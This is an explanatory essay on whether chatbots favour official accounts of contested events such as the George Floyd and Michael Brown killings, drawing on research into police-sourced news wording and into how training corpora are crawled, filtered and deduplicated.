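# Do language models default to institutional accounts of contested events?

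## What it means for a model to favour the official version

Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer many people's questions about news and history, including events on which the parties disagree. For example, police and the family may describe a death in custody differently, or an army may deny a strike that survivors say they saw. A chatbot asked what happened has to give some version, and one suspicion is that it will usually give the version of whichever body holds authority. Whether that would be a fault depends on how good the official version is, which varies a great deal.

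### Two police accounts and how they fared

On 26 May 2020 John Elder, spokesman for the Minneapolis police, sent reporters a statement headed "Man Dies After Medical Incident During Police Interaction". Elder wrote that officers had answered a forgery report, that a man in his forties "physically resisted officers" after leaving his car, and that officers handcuffed him and noted he "appeared to be suffering medical distress" (full text in Axios, *How Minneapolis police initially described George Floyd's murder*, 2021). The man died in hospital a short time later. Elder also wrote that nobody had used a weapon and that body cameras had been running, but he did not mention that an officer had knelt on the man's neck.

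The man was George Floyd. A bystander's phone and the officers' own cameras recorded what Elder had left out. Three officers held Floyd face down on the road from 8:19 p.m. until after 8:28, with Derek Chauvin's knee on the back of his neck. Floyd cried out more than two dozen times that he could not breathe, and he lost consciousness before 8:25. About a minute later, one officer felt for a pulse and told the others he could not find one. They stayed where they were for more than two minutes after that. In the *Press Release Report* (2020), the county medical examiner classified the death as a homicide and named "restraint, and neck compression" in its cause. A jury convicted Chauvin of murder and manslaughter in April 2021. In December he pleaded guilty to federal charges and, according to the Justice Department's *Former Minneapolis Police Officer Derek Chauvin Pleads Guilty in Federal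 Court*, admitted that he kept using force when he knew Floyd had stopped resisting and had lost his pulse.

Little in Elder's statement was false. Floyd did struggle, mostly when officers tried to push him into a police car after handcuffing him, and he was in medical distress. The statement misled readers because it joined the handcuffing and the distress with the word "and", leaving out what happened between them. The Washington Post's Philip Bump, whom Axios quotes, pointed out that this "and" covered more than nine minutes. Elder said that he had relied on sergeants and a dispatch log, had not watched the footage and had not intended to deceive. In a second narrative, also dated 26 May, which appears in the Minneapolis Police Department's *General Offense Public Information Report* (2020), he wrote that officers "restrained the suspect on the ground". This account also omitted the knee,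 and the department had filed the case under counterfeiting. A chatbot that repeated either text line by line would make few false claims but leave its reader with a false picture, so an audit that only checks each sentence for accuracy could miss the problem.

On 9 August 2014, Darren Wilson, a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, fatally shot Michael Brown, an unarmed Black 18-year-old. Jon Belmar, chief of the St. Louis County police, gave the first official account the next day, as reported in NHPR's *St. Louis Police* (2014). Belmar said that Brown had pushed the officer into his car and reached for the officer's gun, that one shot went off inside, and that the struggle moved into the street, where the officer shot Brown several times. He would not say whether Brown had been running away. Several witnesses gave a rival account, in which Brown was surrendering when Wilson killed him.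 Protesters turned that account into the slogan "hands up, don't shoot".

The US Justice Department ran an inquiry independent of the local one, and its investigators canvassed more than 300 homes in search of witnesses. In March 2015 they reported that the physical evidence supported a struggle at the car. They also found that witnesses who described a surrender had contradicted that evidence or their own earlier statements, or had withdrawn what they said. The investigators concluded that the facts did not support charges against Wilson.

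Federal prosecutors were asking whether they could prove a civil rights crime beyond a reasonable doubt, as the Justice Department explained in its announcement, and failing to prove a crime does not make an officer's story true. The official side had also got things wrong. PBS's *Police officer Wilson didn't know Michael Brown was connected to robbery* (2014) records Ferguson's police chief telling reporters that Wilson did not know Brown was a robbery suspect, but federal investigators found that Wilson knew of the theft and had a description. Although one arm of government had cleared another, reluctance to criticise police is a poor explanation of the finding on Wilson. On the same day, the department accused Ferguson's police of "a pattern of unconstitutional policing", as quoted in MPR News' *Ferguson report* (2015). On the central dispute, the official account of the shooting held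 up better than its rival.

### Institutional, mainstream and scholarly accounts

An *institutional account* is the version of an event issued by a body with formal authority or a stake in the matter, such as a police force, government, army or company. "Official account" and "official version" are synonyms. By this definition, the medical examiner's finding and the Justice Department's report are institutional accounts too. In Minneapolis, other institutions overturned the police account with the help of a teenager's phone video. A claim that a model follows "the official version" should therefore specify whose version and from what date.

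A *mainstream account* is the version that large news organisations carry, and it may repeat, qualify or contradict the institutional one. Early on 26 May, the Associated Press led with the video of an officer kneeling on a man's neck and attributed the claim of resistance to Elder by name, in a report CityNews ran as *Black man dies after video shows officer kneeling on neck* (2020). A week later the local paper, the Star Tribune, reported in *Minneapolis police cite 'fluid' situation for troubling misinformation* (2020) that the most credible accounts had come from bystander video and private surveillance footage.

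Scholars may hold a version that differs from both the official and the popular one. Russia celebrates Radio Day on 7 May in honour of Alexander Popov, who demonstrated a receiver in 1895. Popular accounts in English usually name Guglielmo Marconi as the inventor of radio. Historians of technology tend to credit several people, including Heinrich Hertz and Oliver Lodge.

A *contested event* is an incident for which identifiable parties give incompatible accounts of the facts, cause or blame. The parties may still agree on some points. According to CBS News' *Two autopsies both find George Floyd died by homicide*, the county medical examiner and the pathologists hired by George Floyd's family both called his death a homicide, but the family's pathologists attributed it to mechanical asphyxiation and the county to cardiopulmonary arrest during restraint. A good answer can firmly call the death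 a homicide while leaving the mechanism open.

A model's *default* is the version it gives when a neutral question names no source and supplies no evidence. The question has to be neutral because a user's wording can favour one side. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how models respond to politically loaded phrasing, includes two questions that match except that one refers to "Russia's unprovoked invasion" and "the Ukrainian government", and the other to "Russia's special military operation" and "the Kiev regime". Someone who asks about the "special military operation" has already supplied one government's version, and the model may simply repeat it.

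A model's default can change with the language of the question, even when the question is neutral. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examines which country's institutions chatbots take for granted when they answer in English and in Chinese, and describes such a language-dependent default. *Same question, different history* (2026) describes a model that credits Popov in Russian but not in English. Deference to national commemoration cannot fully explain this pattern, because the home-language advantage persists even for claimants with no markers of official commemoration in the paper's count. The amount of ordinary text about a claimant in that language is an obvious candidate for another cause.

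### Four ways an answer can favour an account

An answer can favour the official version by asserting its claims as fact, putting them first, giving them more space, or adopting the institution's wording, even in a sentence that takes no side on the facts. Reporting the claims with attribution ("police say") leaves their truth open, and favours the institution only if the answer doesn't also report the other side's claims.

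The last of these is the easiest to overlook. In CJR's *Stop using 'officer-involved shooting'* (2020), Mya Frazier traced the phrase to a Long Beach detective's remark in a 1972 newspaper profile, probably its first appearance in the American press. By 1974 the Los Angeles police had a section with the phrase in its name, and reporters later dropped the quotation marks around it. A verb like "shoot" needs someone who shoots and someone who gets shot, but the noun phrase needs neither, so a reader cannot tell whether the officer fired the gun or was shot. According to HuffPost's *Major Media Outlets Can't Stop Describing Police Violence As 'Officer-Involved' Incidents*, the Associated Press told its reporters in August 2020 to avoid the term and ask who did the shooting. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety used similar wording in *BCA identifies man, officers involved in Richfield force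 incident* (2026), writing that a man "died during" a "use-of-force incident", although the same release later states plainly that two officers fired their guns.

Wording that obscures who did what can affect how readers assign responsibility. In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) studied four such sentence forms: the passive ("a man was killed by a police officer"), the passive with no agent ("a man was killed"), the noun phrase ("deadly officer-involved shooting") and the verb that needs no cause ("a man dies"). Elder's heading, "Man Dies After Medical Incident", is of the last kind. In American television news from 2013 to 2019, they found these forms in 35.6% of stories about police killings, against 28.8% of stories about civilian homicides with an identified suspect. They also showed 2,402 people a story about a police killing, varying the sentence form. When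 the story mentioned no weapon, the obscuring forms led readers to hold the officer less responsible and to want less accountability. When the dead person had a weapon, the overall effect was no longer statistically significant, though the forms that left out the officer still had a smaller effect. The experiment used news stories, but chatbot answers contain the same kinds of sentence, and there is no obvious reason why the effect should vanish there.

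An invented incident shows how the four can differ. Police in the fictional town of Port Ellery shoot a driver dead during a traffic stop. They say he drove at two officers, but two passers-by say the car was standing still. Nobody has released video.

> Invented answer A: A 34-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting in Port Ellery on 3 March after he drove his car at two officers during a traffic stop. Neither officer was injured.

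> Invented answer B: Port Ellery police say that the officer-involved shooting on 3 March began when a 34-year-old driver accelerated towards two officers during a traffic stop. According to the department, both officers feared for their lives and had ordered him several times to switch off the engine. Some witnesses dispute this.

> Invented answer C: A Port Ellery police officer shot and killed a 34-year-old driver on 3 March. Police say he drove at two officers. Two passers-by say the car was standing still. Nobody has released video, and the investigation is open.

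Answer A states the disputed claim as fact and uses the department's phrase. Answer B attributes every claim, so an audit that checked only for attribution would pass it. But B opens with the police account, gives it nearly all the space and uses police vocabulary, and it never tells the reader what the witnesses saw. Answer C names the shooter and gives each side one sentence. It still puts the police first, but any answer has to put one side first. C may not remain the best answer. If video emerges that shows the car accelerating, C's equal treatment of the two sides would become a defect, and A's central claim would be right.

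### How a model comes to give one version

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and the official version could gain weight at each of them.

The first and largest stage is *pretraining*. Developers feed a neural network a huge corpus of web pages, books and other text, and adjust it to predict each token, or piece of text, from the tokens before it. For a text x₁, x₂, … the procedure lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), a penalty that is larger when the network gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 passages with the same neutral opening, of which 800 continue with the police version and 200 with the family's. The network that minimises the penalty gives the police version a probability of 0.8, whichever version is correct. The official version becomes more probable if newsrooms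 copy a press release into hundreds of stories, or if developers filter their corpus in favour of news and government sites. It can also become less probable when other accounts get more coverage. People wrote far more about Chauvin's trial than about Elder's statement, which makes Floyd's death a poor test of whether models defer to police.

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text and has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. If a passage is written like a police bulletin, the model tends to continue it as a bulletin, whereas it would continue a campaign leaflet differently. A *data prior* is a tendency that a model has because of what its pretraining text contains and how often.

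*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example dialogues, judgements about which of two answers is better, and other rewards. If the people or programs that judge the answers prefer those that rely on government agencies, later answers will rely on them too. A tendency that a developer adds on purpose, through post-training, written policy or instructions, counts as *deliberate tuning*. The judges' habits can also create a tendency that nobody chose, which makes the cause harder to trace.

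Two further influences apply when someone uses the finished product. The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation. An instruction to rely on "authoritative sources" could favour official accounts even if it mentions no particular event. *Retrieval* means fetching documents, often by live web search, and giving them to the model to answer from. In the first hours after an incident, the police statement may be most of what a search can find. The model's answer may also depend on who is named as the source of the documents. *Source preference* is the change in an answer caused only by changing the name or type of source attached to the same claim.

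### The lean and the evidence

All the research on this subject concerns whether a model leans towards the official version and whether it does so more than the evidence warrants.

Counting shows how often a model favours the official version, but judging whether that rate is justified requires a benchmark outside the model. Suppose a model states the police version as fact in seven out of ten disputed incidents. If the evidence available at the time supported the police in nine of the ten, the model favours the police but still accepts their account less often than the evidence warrants. If the evidence supported them in four, the model accepts their account far too often.

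That comparison should use only the evidence available at the time, because it would be unfair to judge an answer from the morning of 26 May 2020 by evidence from the trial. But an answer can sometimes be faulted without hindsight. According to Poynter (2024), the Associated Press's stylebook now warns that police accounts in the first hours after a crime are very incomplete and can be inaccurate. By that standard, a chatbot that had only Elder's statement should still have written "police say".

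## How official statements shape news reports

Reporters relied on officials long before language models were trained on news articles, so a model that favours the police account of a shooting may have learned to do so from journalism. Researchers have measured this reliance by recording who is quoted in a story, how much space each side gets and whose wording the reporter adopts.

### Why reporters turn to officials

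When police kill someone, the department usually knows before any newsroom does, and it employs people to deal with reporters. *Quantifying Media Representation Dynamics Across 25 Years of News Reporting* (Samir, Dhillon and colleagues, 2026) quotes Chan and Chunn, who wrote that police are arguably still "the first authorities to speak about, and therefore frame, the issues" in most crime coverage. A police press release is ready to use and comes with a named spokesman. To get another version, a reporter has to find the family or a witness and decide whether to believe them. *News Sources in the Sociology of the Media* (2024), a research review, traces reporters' choice of sources to professional norms as well as personal judgement.

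Libel law can also encourage outlets to rely on official accounts. Many American states recognise a "fair report" privilege, which protects outlets that accurately report official proceedings and records, and some states extend it to police statements. The privilege applies even if the official was wrong. An outlet that prints a neighbour's accusation against a named officer usually has no such protection. It is harder to say how often this determines what newspapers print.

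Stuart Hall and colleagues gave the best-known theory of why news reports depend on officials in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a book about British alarm over mugging. They argued that reporters turn to recognised institutions because they have deadlines to meet and a duty to be impartial. They called officials "primary definers" because officials therefore supply the first interpretation of an event, and anyone who speaks later has to respond to it. The book *New Media, Old News* summarises their view as saying that officials hold the power because they control the flow of important information.

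Hall's theory works less well when officials disagree. Philip Schlesinger and Howard Tumber, whom *New Media, Old News* also discusses, described sources as competing for journalists' attention. The Floyd case, in which the county medical examiner contradicted the police, fits their description better than Hall's.

In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), Lance Bennett proposed that journalists "index" the range of views in the news to the range of views in mainstream government debate. In his account, critics outside government get a respectful hearing when powerful people inside it are already saying something similar.

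Bennett's test case was the New York Times's coverage, from January 1983 to October 1986, of US funding for the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Two coders read the newspaper's index entries for 2,148 articles and editorials. They found 889 opinions on the policy in the entries for news articles. Of these opinions, 604 (68%) came from US government officials and bodies, and only 139, including opinion polls, came from Americans outside government. For most of this period the House of Representatives resisted military aid to the contras. It dropped its resistance in 1986, and opposing opinions from outside government then almost disappeared from the paper, although polls had shown a solid majority against the policy.

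The result concerns opinions about a policy, so it may not carry over to accounts of an incident, such as a dispute about whether a car was moving. But the theory predicts that the police version of a contested event will dominate coverage most when no other official disputes it, and that critics will get more space once a prosecutor or mayor takes their side.

### Whose views appear in the news

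Samir and colleagues counted whose views appear in about 4,000 articles on police-involved deaths since 2000, published by 235 Canadian outlets. They sorted every paragraph into three classes. A "bureaucrat" paragraph gives the view of police officers, their unions and defence lawyers, the agencies that investigate them, coroners, prosecutors or elected officials. A "civilian" paragraph gives the view of relatives, neighbours, eyewitnesses, the family's lawyers or campaign groups. A "context" paragraph gives nobody's view.

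A bureaucrat paragraph gives an institution's view rather than merely mentioning the institution. Ontario's Special Investigations Unit, for example, examines deaths involving police. A paragraph that reports the unit's conclusion that an officer did nothing wrong is a bureaucrat paragraph, but one that only explains that the unit investigates all such deaths is context.

One member of the team labelled 2,158 paragraphs in 100 articles by hand. A second labelled 15 of those articles independently, and the two agreed well (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The team then trained a small language model to label the rest. Newspapers give a spokeswoman's title once and then use only her surname, so the software gathers all the paragraphs that mention the same person and labels them together. On 25 articles kept out of training, it scored 0.76 on F1,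 a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, against 0.38 for random guessing. Most errors confused the "context" class with another class. The software rarely labelled an official as a civilian, and the overall proportion it assigned to each class was almost exactly right.

In the median article, officials' views took up 33.3% of the paragraphs and civilians' views 11.8%. The civilian share rose sharply from 2020 and peaked at 30% in 2023, then fell back towards its old level in 2024 and 2025. Samir and colleagues connect the rise with public scrutiny of the police in those years, but they show only that the two coincided. The hand-labelled articles used to check the software covered incidents from 2000 to 2017 and from 2024 to 2025, but none from the years when the civilian share rose.

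The five outlets with the most articles gave officials similar amounts of space, from 31% to 35%. The space given to civilians varied more, from 23.2% in the median Toronto Star article to 2.5% at CTV and zero at Global News, so at least half of Global News's articles contained no civilian view. CTV and Global News publish shorter, faster stories, which Samir and colleagues suggest depend on police press releases. This is plausible, but they did not trace articles back to releases.

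The labels record who is speaking, not what they say, so the three-to-one ratio doesn't show that the police version gets three times the space of its rivals. A prosecutor who charges an officer and the union that defends him both count as bureaucrats. The medical examiner who classified Floyd's death as a homicide would be grouped with the spokesman who called it a medical incident. Samir and colleagues defend the grouping with earlier Canadian research by Sutton, who found that official sources often supported the police or were neutral, and rarely criticized them. That finding makes the ratio a fair rough guide to the balance of sympathy in Canada.

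The method could also miss the strongest form of deference, which is reporting the police account as fact. If a reporter writes "the man drove at two officers" without adding "police say", nobody appears to be giving a view, so the method may count the paragraph as context. Context made up 45% of the hand-labelled test paragraphs.

For *To Protect and To Serve?* (2021), Ziems and Yang collected 82,100 articles on 7,679 police killings in the United States between 2013 and 2020, taking up to 30 Google results for each victim from within a month of the event. They wrote rules to detect 15 features of a story, such as a mention of the victim's race or a claim introduced by "according to". Their comparison of liberal and conservative outlets uses only 1,090 articles from outlets that the website Media Bias Fact Check rates as left or extreme left, and 1,002 from those it rates as right or extreme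 right. Most of the other articles came from outlets with no rating.

| Share of articles that mention or cite | Liberal outlets | Conservative outlets |
|---|---|---|
| An official source | 58.6% | 80.8% |
| An unofficial source | 70.8% | 78.0% |
| That the victim was armed | 43.9% | 58.8% |
| That the victim attacked | 36.9% | 53.9% |
| That the victim was unarmed | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| The victim's race | 42.8% | 21.4% |
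| Police violence as a wider problem | 42.8% | 29.1% |

Conservative outlets were also more likely to cover cases in which the victim was armed and attacking. This difference in coverage does not explain the differences in framing, which grew when Ziems and Yang accounted for it. Conservative articles cited officials more often than liberal articles did, but they also cited unofficial sources slightly more often. When liberal articles cited an official, they tended to do so earlier in the story than conservative articles did.

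In these figures, liberal outlets cited unofficial sources more often than official ones, which looks like the opposite of the Canadian result. Samir and colleagues attribute this to how official sources were defined. They say Ziems and Yang counted only police officers as official and treated others, such as police media-relations staff, as unofficial. An article that quoted only a police department's spokeswoman could therefore appear to have independent sources. The rules for detecting sources were also unreliable, since only 65% of the unofficial sources they identified were correct in a check against 50 hand-labelled articles. The comparison between the two groups of outlets is more reliable than the absolute levels, provided that the rules made errors about equally often in both groups.

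One result from Ziems and Yang is relevant to Bennett's theory. Articles mentioned victims' race and unarmed status more often in the day or two after protests grew, and the reverse pattern did not hold. The correlations were very weak, all below 0.1, but together with the Canadian rise after 2020, they suggest that people outside government can sometimes widen the coverage before officials disagree.

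### Whose wording appears in the news

A story can quote both sides and still describe the death in the police department's language. Moreno-Medina and colleagues measured this using captions from American local and national television news. They matched stories aired within seven days of a death to 5,759 fatal police shootings and 7,943 civilian gun homicides. They included only homicides with a named suspect, because a newsroom that does not know who fired has little choice but to write "a man was shot".

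In the researchers' main results, 35.6% of sentences about killings by police obscured who acted, compared with 28.8% of sentences about killings by civilians, although in their introduction they describe these figures as shares of stories. Nearly two-thirds of sentences about police killings were therefore direct. The difference of about 7 percentage points remained when the researchers compared coverage on the same station and allowed for the victim's age, sex and race. It grew to 12 points in the first sentence of a story, which viewers are most likely to notice. It was also larger when nobody had reported a weapon (13 points) than when the victim was allegedly armed (about 6). Newspapers showed a similar pattern overall, except that they used noun phrases more for killings by civilians.

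The importance of this difference depends on which sentence forms account for it, because they did not affect readers equally. In the experiment, everyone read about the same incident, but the opening varied from "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man" to "A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting". The two versions that named no killer lowered the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points, or 13%. They also reduced support for departmental punishment by 7% and for legal penalties by 8%. The passive that still named the officer ("was killed by a police officer") had no significant effect on any of these measures.

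Saying the man was "reportedly armed" also lowered readers' judgments of the officer's moral responsibility by 9 points, and it cut support for the two kinds of penalty by much more, 19% and 22%. Leaving out the officer therefore affected readers, but less than information that bears on whether the shooting was justified.

On television, sentences with no explicit agent account for 3.4 of the overall difference of about 7.4 points. In first sentences, they account for 7.1 of 12 points. The forms that changed readers' judgements are thus more common in coverage of police killings, most clearly in first sentences, but viewers hear them less often than the headline figure of 35.6% suggests.

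Readers also tended to reuse wording they had seen only minutes earlier. At the end of the experiment, participants retold the story in their own words, and the researchers coded about half of these accounts. Among people who had read the active version, 92% wrote that an officer had shot or killed the man. The share was 16 points lower among those who had read that he "died". Use of the active voice was 14 points lower after the plain passive than after the active version, and 35 points lower after "died". Retellings like these could also spread a news report's grammar through the text that models learn from.

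Some of the wording in news reports probably comes from the police. Samir and colleagues cite an analysis by Walby and Alabi of 85 Canadian police press releases, which found euphemism, passive sentences and little information beyond procedure. Moreno-Medina and colleagues looked for a direct link by matching written accounts of police shootings, published by six large American departments including Los Angeles and Houston, to 1,366 television stories about 60 deaths. When a department's account left out the agent more often, so did the television coverage, even among deaths involving the same department. They estimate that the share of television sentences without an agent is about 22 percentage points higher when the police account never names the agent than when it does so in every sentence. The link was stronger for stations in the department's own media market (27 points) than for stations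 elsewhere (18).

This is a correlation based on 60 deaths. Police and reporters might each write vaguely about an incident because it was confusing, and the published police accounts may not be the ones reporters had. But political explanations fit the data less well. The difference in how stations covered police and civilian killings did not vary significantly with how the local area voted, the station's political slant or ownership by Sinclair, a conservative broadcaster.

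Ziems and Yang, by contrast, found that conservative outlets used the passive without an agent 61% more often than liberal ones, relative to article length. The gap was 39% after they adjusted for conservative articles saying more about the victim. The two findings are compatible because Ziems and Yang compared outlets at the political extremes with each other, whereas Moreno-Medina and colleagues compared police killings with civilian killings. A conservative outlet that wrote "was shot" about every kind of killing would add to the gap between outlets but not to the gap between police and civilian killings.

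### Whether corrections catch up with first reports

A misleading first report would matter less if later reports corrected it just as prominently. In the Floyd case, the later reports were far more prominent than the first, but few corrections come with a video seen around the world. To find out what normally happens, researchers would need a set of incidents in which the first official account later proved wrong. They could then count how many outlets carried the original claim, how many carried the correction, and how many updated their old pages.

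None of these three studies of police coverage was designed to do that. Moreno-Medina and colleagues followed coverage for seven days after each death and Ziems and Yang for a month, but many official findings take longer. Samir and colleagues cover 25 years, but they report changes by calendar year, not by time since each death. The nearest evidence is that television stories used more obscuring language for police killings than for other killings, and the difference was much the same on the day of a shooting, the next day and later that week. This evidence covers only phrasing, and a station could withdraw a false claim about a weapon but still say "officer-involved shooting".

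Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text, so the balance between claims and corrections matters. Suppose 60 outlets print a police claim, 20 of them later report that it was false, and nobody edits the original articles. A corpus with all 80 articles has three that assert the claim for every one that corrects it, and the corrections probably repeat the claim before denying it.

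## How much official and news text reaches the training data

A press release or news report can affect pretraining only if it ends up in the corpus, and developers throw away most of what they collect. Suppose that after the invented shooting in Port Ellery, the police department posts its version as a press release on the town's website, and one of the passers-by writes on a personal blog that the car was standing still. A program called a crawler first has to copy both pages. Developers then discard pages that are in the wrong language or badly formed, remove duplicates, score the rest for quality, and decide how much of each kind of text to use.

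Most companies keep their training data secret, so the evidence comes mainly from open corpora. Researchers build these largely from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has stored hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008.

### What the open corpora contain

Government websites supply very little of the text. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, had annotators label the purpose of several thousand websites behind three open corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). They estimated that government sites account for 0.8% to 0.9% of tokens, news sites for 11.5% to 22.9% and blogs for 16.3% to 23.2%, depending on the corpus. The margins of error are wide, at least 11 percentage points either way for blogs. News comes mostly from big sites. About half of the 2,000 largest sources are news sites, compared with 5% of a random sample.

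*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in C4, a dataset drawn from a single crawl in April 2019. The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and Al Jazeera were among the dataset's best-represented sites, and a significant amount of text came from US government addresses. US military sites supplied only about 34 million of C4's 156 billion tokens, or roughly 0.02%.

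Counting by website misses company press releases and any official statement that someone else reprints. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted pages by format instead. They had a large language model label a sample of pages, trained a small classifier on those labels, and ran it over 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl. They used 24 formats. Reports on current events by journalists at news organisations ("News Article") made up 9.0% of the text. Press releases and other announcements by organisations ("News (Org.)") made up 3.4%, and personal blogs made up 22.9%.

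The 3.4% includes announcements by universities, companies and non-profits, even those of a civil liberties group that criticises the police. Statements by police forces and governments must therefore make up much less than 3.4%. Since journalists' reports take up nearly three times as much text as all organisations' announcements, most of the official wording in a corpus probably arrives inside news stories. The reporting habits described in the previous section would then matter more than police departments' own websites. Most personal blogs have nothing to do with contested events, so the large share for blogs doesn't mean that critics get a large share.

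### Which sites let crawlers in

A website can post a file called robots.txt that lists pages crawlers should not visit, but compliance is voluntary. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies which found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed these files. However, Longpre and colleagues note accusations that several AI developers had bypassed them.

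Reputable news sites are far more likely than misinformation sites to block AI crawlers in robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable share had been 23% in September 2023. A site that bars one crawler may still allow others, but by May 2025 about 48% of reputable sites barred Common Crawl's, which matters most for open corpora.

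Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not check what crawlers did or what entered any training set. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found a large gap, with 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting barring OpenAI's training crawler, against 3.7% of those rated low. They then examined FineWeb, a cleaned English corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and found that the share of tokens from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between its 2020 and 2025 releases. Both shares count only outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check has rated. Blocking is an obvious explanation for the fall, but other changes in the crawl could also have caused it.

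If police and government sites stay open to crawlers while newspapers block them, a corpus will contain more official statements relative to independent reporting. This may well be happening, but the evidence is indirect. Longpre and colleagues found that news sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the rise in blocking, and they expected crawls to shift towards the websites of organisations and shops. A police department also has little reason to block crawlers, since it wants people to read its press releases and doesn't sell them. However, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put government sites in the same category as news sites, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not study government sites at all. Published counts for police forces, ministries or press-release services are hard to find.

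The blog is probably open to crawlers as well, since only 10.6% of the million most visited websites fully block OpenAI's training crawler. But the company that hosts a blog can block crawlers without the blogger's consent. The blogging platform Medium announced in 2023 that it would block AI crawlers across its site. So neither Port Ellery page has a clear advantage at this first step. A local newspaper report that quotes both the police and the passers-by is the most likely to be left out.

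Licensing deals bring back some of the lost journalism. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others, which they attribute to licensing agreements. This should strengthen the mainstream account in OpenAI's data, but not in open corpora or the data of companies without such deals. Nobody outside the companies can say by how much. OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and live search, so the access publishers give it doesn't show how many articles it trains on. These deals also go to large publishers, and neither the passer-by nor a small-town newspaper is likely to get one.

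Blocking doesn't remove copies that crawlers have already made. Of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu (a subset of FineWeb) that Common Crawl collected before 2024, more than 20% came from pages that sites had closed to its crawler by August 2025. Much of the reporting on George Floyd's death is therefore still available in old crawls, but reporting on a shooting today may never be collected.

### Rules about language and form

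After the crawl, developers filter pages by simple rules, regardless of what the pages claim. C4's rules remove any page with fewer than five sentences, any line that lacks closing punctuation, and any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. These rules would remove a two-sentence police bulletin, and could remove an entire blog post because it quoted an officer swearing.

The list of obscenities removed about 8% of pages but 21% of tokens from C4, based on the versions Dodge and colleagues published with and without it, so the removed pages were longer than average. It disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about gay and transgender people. In a dispute about an American police shooting, the account of a Black witness who writes in that dialect is therefore more likely to be excluded than a police spokesman's. Other filters of this kind remove much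 less text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, a 2025 benchmark of harm filters, a list of hate terms and a set of classifiers each removed under 1% of sentences.

Language filters can have a similar effect. C4 kept only pages that software classified as English with a probability of at least 0.99. This filter would remove a witness's post written in Spanish or in a mix of Spanish and English, but keep the department's English press release.

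Many eyewitnesses give their accounts only in comments under someone else's article. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports what share of pages with comments passed the filters of Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. The rule-based filters passed 28.8% of such pages, the language filters 40.4% and the quality filter 47.1%. These losses are heavy, but without matching rates for press releases we can't tell which kind of page is filtered out more often. Press releases probably survive more often, because their formal, edited prose helps them pass rules designed to catch messy pages. This is an inference from the rules, since none of these studies ran both kinds of page through the same filters.

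Developers can change their filtering rules when they notice that the rules remove useful text. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), standard rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens from web pages on science, code and mathematics, so Beam's developers separated out those subjects before filtering. They had a clear reason to keep technical pages, but few developers would notice if their rules removed witness accounts.

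### Removing duplicates

Newspapers often reprint press releases, which repeats official wording in the training data, but removing duplicates can cancel this advantage. The C4 dataset keeps only one copy of any three-sentence passage that appears more than once. If 50 newspapers print the same three sentences from the police, deduplication removes 49 of the copies and leaves each reporter's own sentences, along with any blog post that appears only once.

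The previous section imagined 60 outlets printing a police claim and 20 later reporting that it was false. Suppose all 60 had copied the press release word for word, and each of the 20 wrote its own correction. Removing every duplicate would leave one page with the claim and 20 with the correction. But if 40 of the 60 had reworded the release, 41 pages would still assert the claim, about twice as many as correct it. Repetition therefore helps the official version more when more reporters reword the release.

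Deduplication software misses many copies. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) searched several open corpora for copies of Wikipedia articles. They found pages in C4 that differed only in spacing, and exact duplicates in RedPajama that its makers' software should have caught. Such software could also miss a copy of a press release with a new headline and a changed first line.

Most press releases don't spread far. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) matched press releases, many of them from companies, with the news coverage they received. Of the 32,789 releases that got any coverage, 28,735 (88%) appeared in exactly one outlet. This count may understate copying, because the researchers dropped articles nearly identical to the release. Releases about government were the most likely of all topics to get coverage, which suggests that official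 statements spread further than the average release, and police shootings attract more reporters than product launches do.

Some developers remove reprinted press releases on purpose. *Reading the News* (2026), which adapted language models to Swedish journalism, deleted them from its news articles along with public records, birthday greetings and obituaries. This filtering probably affects press releases more than blog posts, although nobody has measured its effect for accounts of a contested event.

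### What quality filters keep

The remaining pages then go through a quality filter, usually a small model that scores each page. The developer decides what counts as quality by choosing the examples or instructions used to train the model.

OpenAI trained the filter for GPT-3, its 2020 model, to separate Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. They used an open replica of the popular web articles, and its biggest sources were the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times, so professional journalism was part of the filter's definition of quality.

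The researchers ran the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. For example, a doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score. All the factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

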